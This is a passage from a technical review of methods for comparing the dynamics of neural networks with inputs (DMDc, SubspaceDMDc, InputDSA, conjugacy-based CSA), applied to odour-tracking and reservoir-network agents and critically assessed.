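Before comparing models, the analyst has to fit them, and if the recording misses part of the state, DMDc mixes the hidden dynamics into $B$. This is the normal situation in neuroscience, where electrodes pick up a few hundred neurons out of millions. SubspaceDMDc, the estimator that Huang and colleagues built for InputDSA, assumes a hidden state $x$ of which the recording $y$ contains only a linear readout:

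$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = Mx_t .$$

It reconstructs $x$ before it fits anything, using a classical algorithm known as N4SID:

1. For each moment in the recording, collect a window of past measurements and inputs, a window of future measurements, and the future inputs.
2. Remove from the past and future windows whatever the future inputs explain linearly.
3. Regress what is left of the future measurements on what is left of the past, and apply the resulting coefficients to the past data. In a linear system, the past affects the future only through the present state, so these predictions vary in only as many directions as the state has.
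4. Take an SVD of the predictions, which gives an estimate of the state at each moment.
5. Regress each estimated state on the previous one and the input to obtain $A$ and $B$.

The estimated state already contains the lingering effects of old inputs, so $B$ has to account only for the current one. Step 3 also removes much of the measurement noise, because fresh noise has no relation to the past. (The printed pseudocode omits the multiplication by the past data in step 3. Without it, the columns do not correspond to moments in time.)

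The test with known answers used four recordings of each of the four partly recorded systems described earlier. The silhouette score measures how well the recordings group by true matrix. For each recording, it compares $a$, the average distance to recordings with the same true matrix, with $b$, the average distance to the others. When $a$ is smaller than $b$, the score is $1 - a/b$.

| Estimator | Grouping by state matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
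|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.60 | – |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| SubspaceDMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one sample set, but SubspaceDMDc also gave the best separation over 100 random repetitions. For the state matrix, its advantage is smaller than it looks from the scores. Huang and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 can occur with perfectly separate groups, so DMDc may already have distinguished the state matrices. The advantage is clear for the input matrix, because with DMDc, recordings that shared an input matrix were on average still about four fifths as far apart as recordings that did not.

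The test shows that SubspaceDMDc can handle hidden variables, but the inputs were filtered random noise, unrelated to the state. An agent's observations also depend on its own earlier actions, and the simulations did not include this feedback.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared recurrent networks at 20 points in training as they learned to move a simulated fingertip to random targets. When they replaced the true observations with random numbers, the distances between state matrices still correlated strongly with the original ones, which suggests that accounting for the inputs did little to improve the state comparison on this task. The input distances were more sensitive and needed a substitute that resembled the real observations, such as the network's actions combined with the fingertip's position.

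### Agents that track an odour

The main application to trained agents involves a task in which an artificial fly searches for the source of an odour in a windy two-dimensional arena. The source emits puffs that drift downwind and spread out, so the fly smells it only now and then. At each step, the fly's recurrent network receives three numbers, two for the wind direction relative to the fly and one for the local odour concentration. The network's output sets how sharply the fly turns and how fast it moves.

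Huang and colleagues trained 15 agents independently and compared the best five with the worst five. Over 200 test episodes, the best five found the source 20 to 65 per cent of the time, and the worst five never found it. The fits used SubspaceDMDc with 40 delays and a rank of 50.

The successful agents had similar input-driven dynamics, clearly separate from those of the failing agents, which also differed among themselves. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in their intrinsic dynamics. Comparisons every 20 updates during training showed that agents in both groups at first grew less alike in their input-driven dynamics. The successful ones later converged, while the failing ones kept drifting apart. Huang and colleagues call this pattern, in which good solutions are alike and bad ones vary, the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel.

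The singular values of $B$ also fell off more slowly in the successful agents, which Huang and colleagues interpret as inputs exciting more dimensions of the network. There are only three inputs, so $B$ has at most three nonzero singular values. Values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 (made-up numbers) would mean that the network responds to three independent combinations of wind and odour, while 1, 0.1 and 0.05 would mean that it responds mainly to one.

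In a blog post about the work, Huang and colleagues conclude that successful tracking relies on input-driven computation "rather than internal memory", but the evidence does not establish this. With five agents in each group, a real difference in memory could easily fail to reach significance. The ten pairs within a group are also not independent, because each agent appears in four of them. And if all the agents had similar memory, the groups would not differ even if the task required it. Resetting the hidden state during an episode would test directly whether an agent needs its memory.

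Estimation error could also explain some of the diversity among the failing agents. An agent that soon loses the plume smells almost nothing for the rest of the episode, so its recording contains little information about how the network responds to odour. The odour column of $B$ would then be uncertain, and five uncertain estimates would differ even if the networks did not. Feeding the same observations to all ten networks would remove this difference in odour exposure.

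Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DMDc and found a similar pattern in the input-driven dynamics but not in the intrinsic dynamics. The main result therefore holds under both estimators, but the result about intrinsic dynamics depends on which one is used.

### One hundred fixed networks

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, looked for the same principle in *reservoir* networks, whose recurrent weights are set in advance and never change. Training adjusts only the policy that reads the activations. They built 100 reservoirs, 20 from each of five classes of connection pattern. Some classes have dense communities like those in maps of brain wiring, and one is purely random. Each reservoir served as the memory of an agent that controlled a simulated body, such as a hopper, a two-legged walker or a swimmer, from incomplete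 observations. The input to the fit combined the current observation with the previous action and reward.

Total reward varied widely between reservoirs, from 221 to 3,010 on the hopper and from 124 to 1,891 on the walker. Mai and Clarke report that the ten best agents on each task had similar dynamics even when their wiring differed, while the dynamics of the ten worst differed from one another. They take this as confirmation of the Anna Karenina principle, based on the pattern in the distance matrices, but give no significance test. On two other tasks, a four-legged body and a running one, learning was much more uniform, and the dynamics of all the agents converged in a similar way.

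The wiring did not predict performance. Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the correlation between the difference in wiring, measured by eight descriptors, and the difference in reward was at most 0.012 in absolute value. But each reservoir was trained only once, so a low reward may reflect an unlucky run rather than a poor reservoir. Mai and Clarke name repeated runs as the most important extension. The comparison of dynamics is uncertain for the same reason, because a second run could change which reservoirs are among the best ten.

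The convergence is also hard to interpret because training did not change the networks' recurrent weights, so it cannot have made the networks themselves more alike. Either the best ten reservoirs were similar from the start in some way that the eight descriptors miss, or the fits became similar because the agents were doing similar things. The second explanation is plausible, since the fitted matrices of a nonlinear network depend on the states it visits. Ten agents that walk well receive similar rhythmic observations, while ten that fall over may each fall in a different way. In that case the principle would hold for the agents' behaviour, and the fitted matrices would be similar only because the behaviour was. Running all the reservoirs on one shared sequence of observations would distinguish the two explanations here too.

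### Why the two studies chose different estimators

Mai and Clarke first tried N4SID, the algorithm behind SubspaceDMDc, but it failed, with some distances exceeding one million. They returned to plain DMDc, which gave stable, bounded distances, and argued that it was suitable because they could observe the reservoir's state. Huang and colleagues also write that DMDc is adequate when the state is fully observed. Their evidence for SubspaceDMDc comes from simulations with 18 of 20 variables hidden and from brain recordings. In recordings from rats making a decision, for example, SubspaceDMDc found a change in dynamics around the moment of commitment that DMDc missed, almost certainly because most of the neurons were not recorded.

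The choice is less clear for the odour-tracking agents. An analyst can record every unit of an artificial network, but a linear model of limited rank still leaves out some directions of the network's activity and all the nonlinear effects, which act somewhat like hidden variables. That may be why the two estimators disagreed about the intrinsic dynamics.

Mai and Clarke suggest that N4SID failed because their reservoirs operate close to chaos, which may have produced nearly singular matrices. Feedback from the agent's actions may also explain the failure. In *On the ill-conditioning of subspace identification with inputs*, Chiuso and Picci (2004) note that N4SID can perform surprisingly badly when past signals and future inputs are nearly parallel. They trace such failures mainly to near collinearity between the state and the future inputs, and to inputs that vary too little. Mai and Clarke's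 input includes the agent's previous action, which the policy computed from the reservoir's state, so the state and future inputs may well be nearly collinear. In a separate test without an agent, Mai and Clarke attribute another failure of InputDSA to an input with too few dimensions.

A small error in the fit can produce a distance above one million, because the controllability matrix contains high powers of $A$ and the distance squares them. For example, an eigenvalue of 1.15 raised to the 50th power is about 1,080, and the square of 1,080 is more than a million. Huang and colleagues warn about eigenvalues above 1 and stop adding powers of $A$ when the powers become numerically unreliable.

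Bounded distances do not show that DMDc was accurate, either, because collinearity between state and input can make its coefficients small but wrong. The inputs may also be mistimed. Mai and Clarke define the state at time $t$ as the reservoir's state *after* it processes the input at time $t$, but their linear model uses that same input to predict the next state. If the code follows this definition, the model omits the input that drives each update. The reservoir equation in their appendix uses a different convention, under which the pairing is correct.

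### Is a rotation the right match?

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) object to the alignment itself. They count two systems as performing the same computation if they are *topologically conjugate*, meaning some relabelling of states turns every trajectory of one into a trajectory of the other. They show that an orthogonal match between Koopman matrices is neither necessary nor sufficient for topological conjugacy.

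Matching Koopman operators are not sufficient to show that two systems are equivalent, because different systems can have matching operators. In one example, one system steps along endless sequences of coin tosses and the other along endless sequences of rolls of a three-sided die. Their Koopman operators are identical up to the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation. But $2^n$ coin sequences repeat every $n$ steps, compared with $3^n$ die sequences, so no relabelling can match the systems.

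It is not necessary because most relabellings are not rotations, and even a change of units can be enough. The matrices

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}$$

are the earlier example of transient growth in two sets of units. A rotation cannot change the Frobenius norm of a matrix, and these norms are 2.37 and 1.29, so the DSA distance is at least 1.08. (The example is a hand calculation, not one from the paper.)

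Godara and colleagues propose searching through actual relabellings instead. For each candidate, their method, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), computes the matrix $P$ that translates the functions used for one system into those used for the other. It then measures how far $PF$ is from $GP$, where $F$ and $G$ are the two Koopman matrices. In one test, they described the same ten systems once with sines and cosines and once with polynomials, which should not change the distances between systems. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.977 with CSA and 0.671 with DSA. DSA also failed on time-delay data, its usual setting, giving large distances between simple systems and relabelled copies of them.

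CSA had an advantage in these tests because the family of relabellings it searched always included the correct one. Nobody knows which family to search for two trained networks with dozens of units each. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their contribution as a clarification rather than a finished tool.

Huang and colleagues had already argued for using rotations, because other changes of coordinates can alter transient growth. They found that the odour-tracking models were non-normal enough for such growth to matter, and they wanted the comparison to reflect it. Using only rotations is sensible if the scale of the activations means the same thing in every network. But if one network uses larger activations and its later layers compensate, the difference in scale is irrelevant to the computation, and a rotation cannot remove it.

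*Beyond DSA* does not discuss InputDSA, but its objection also applies there because InputDSA uses the same class of alignments. No reply appears to have been published as of early December 2026. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two of DSA's original developers, presents a faster version of DSA that keeps the orthogonal alignment, but it appeared before the criticism.

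For the studies of agents, the objection affects the failing groups most. Their large distances could partly reflect differences in scale or coordinates. Inputs make this easy to check. If two models receive the same inputs and those inputs reach every direction, only one linear change of coordinates could turn the first model into the second, namely $T = \mathcal{C}_2\mathcal{C}_1^{+}$. The analyst can compute $T$ and see how far $T\mathcal{C}_1$ still is from $\mathcal{C}_2$. If the failing agents remain far apart under this looser alignment, differences in linear coordinates cannot explain their diversity. (The check is an inference from linear control theory, and it becomes unreliable when the inputs barely reach some directions.)
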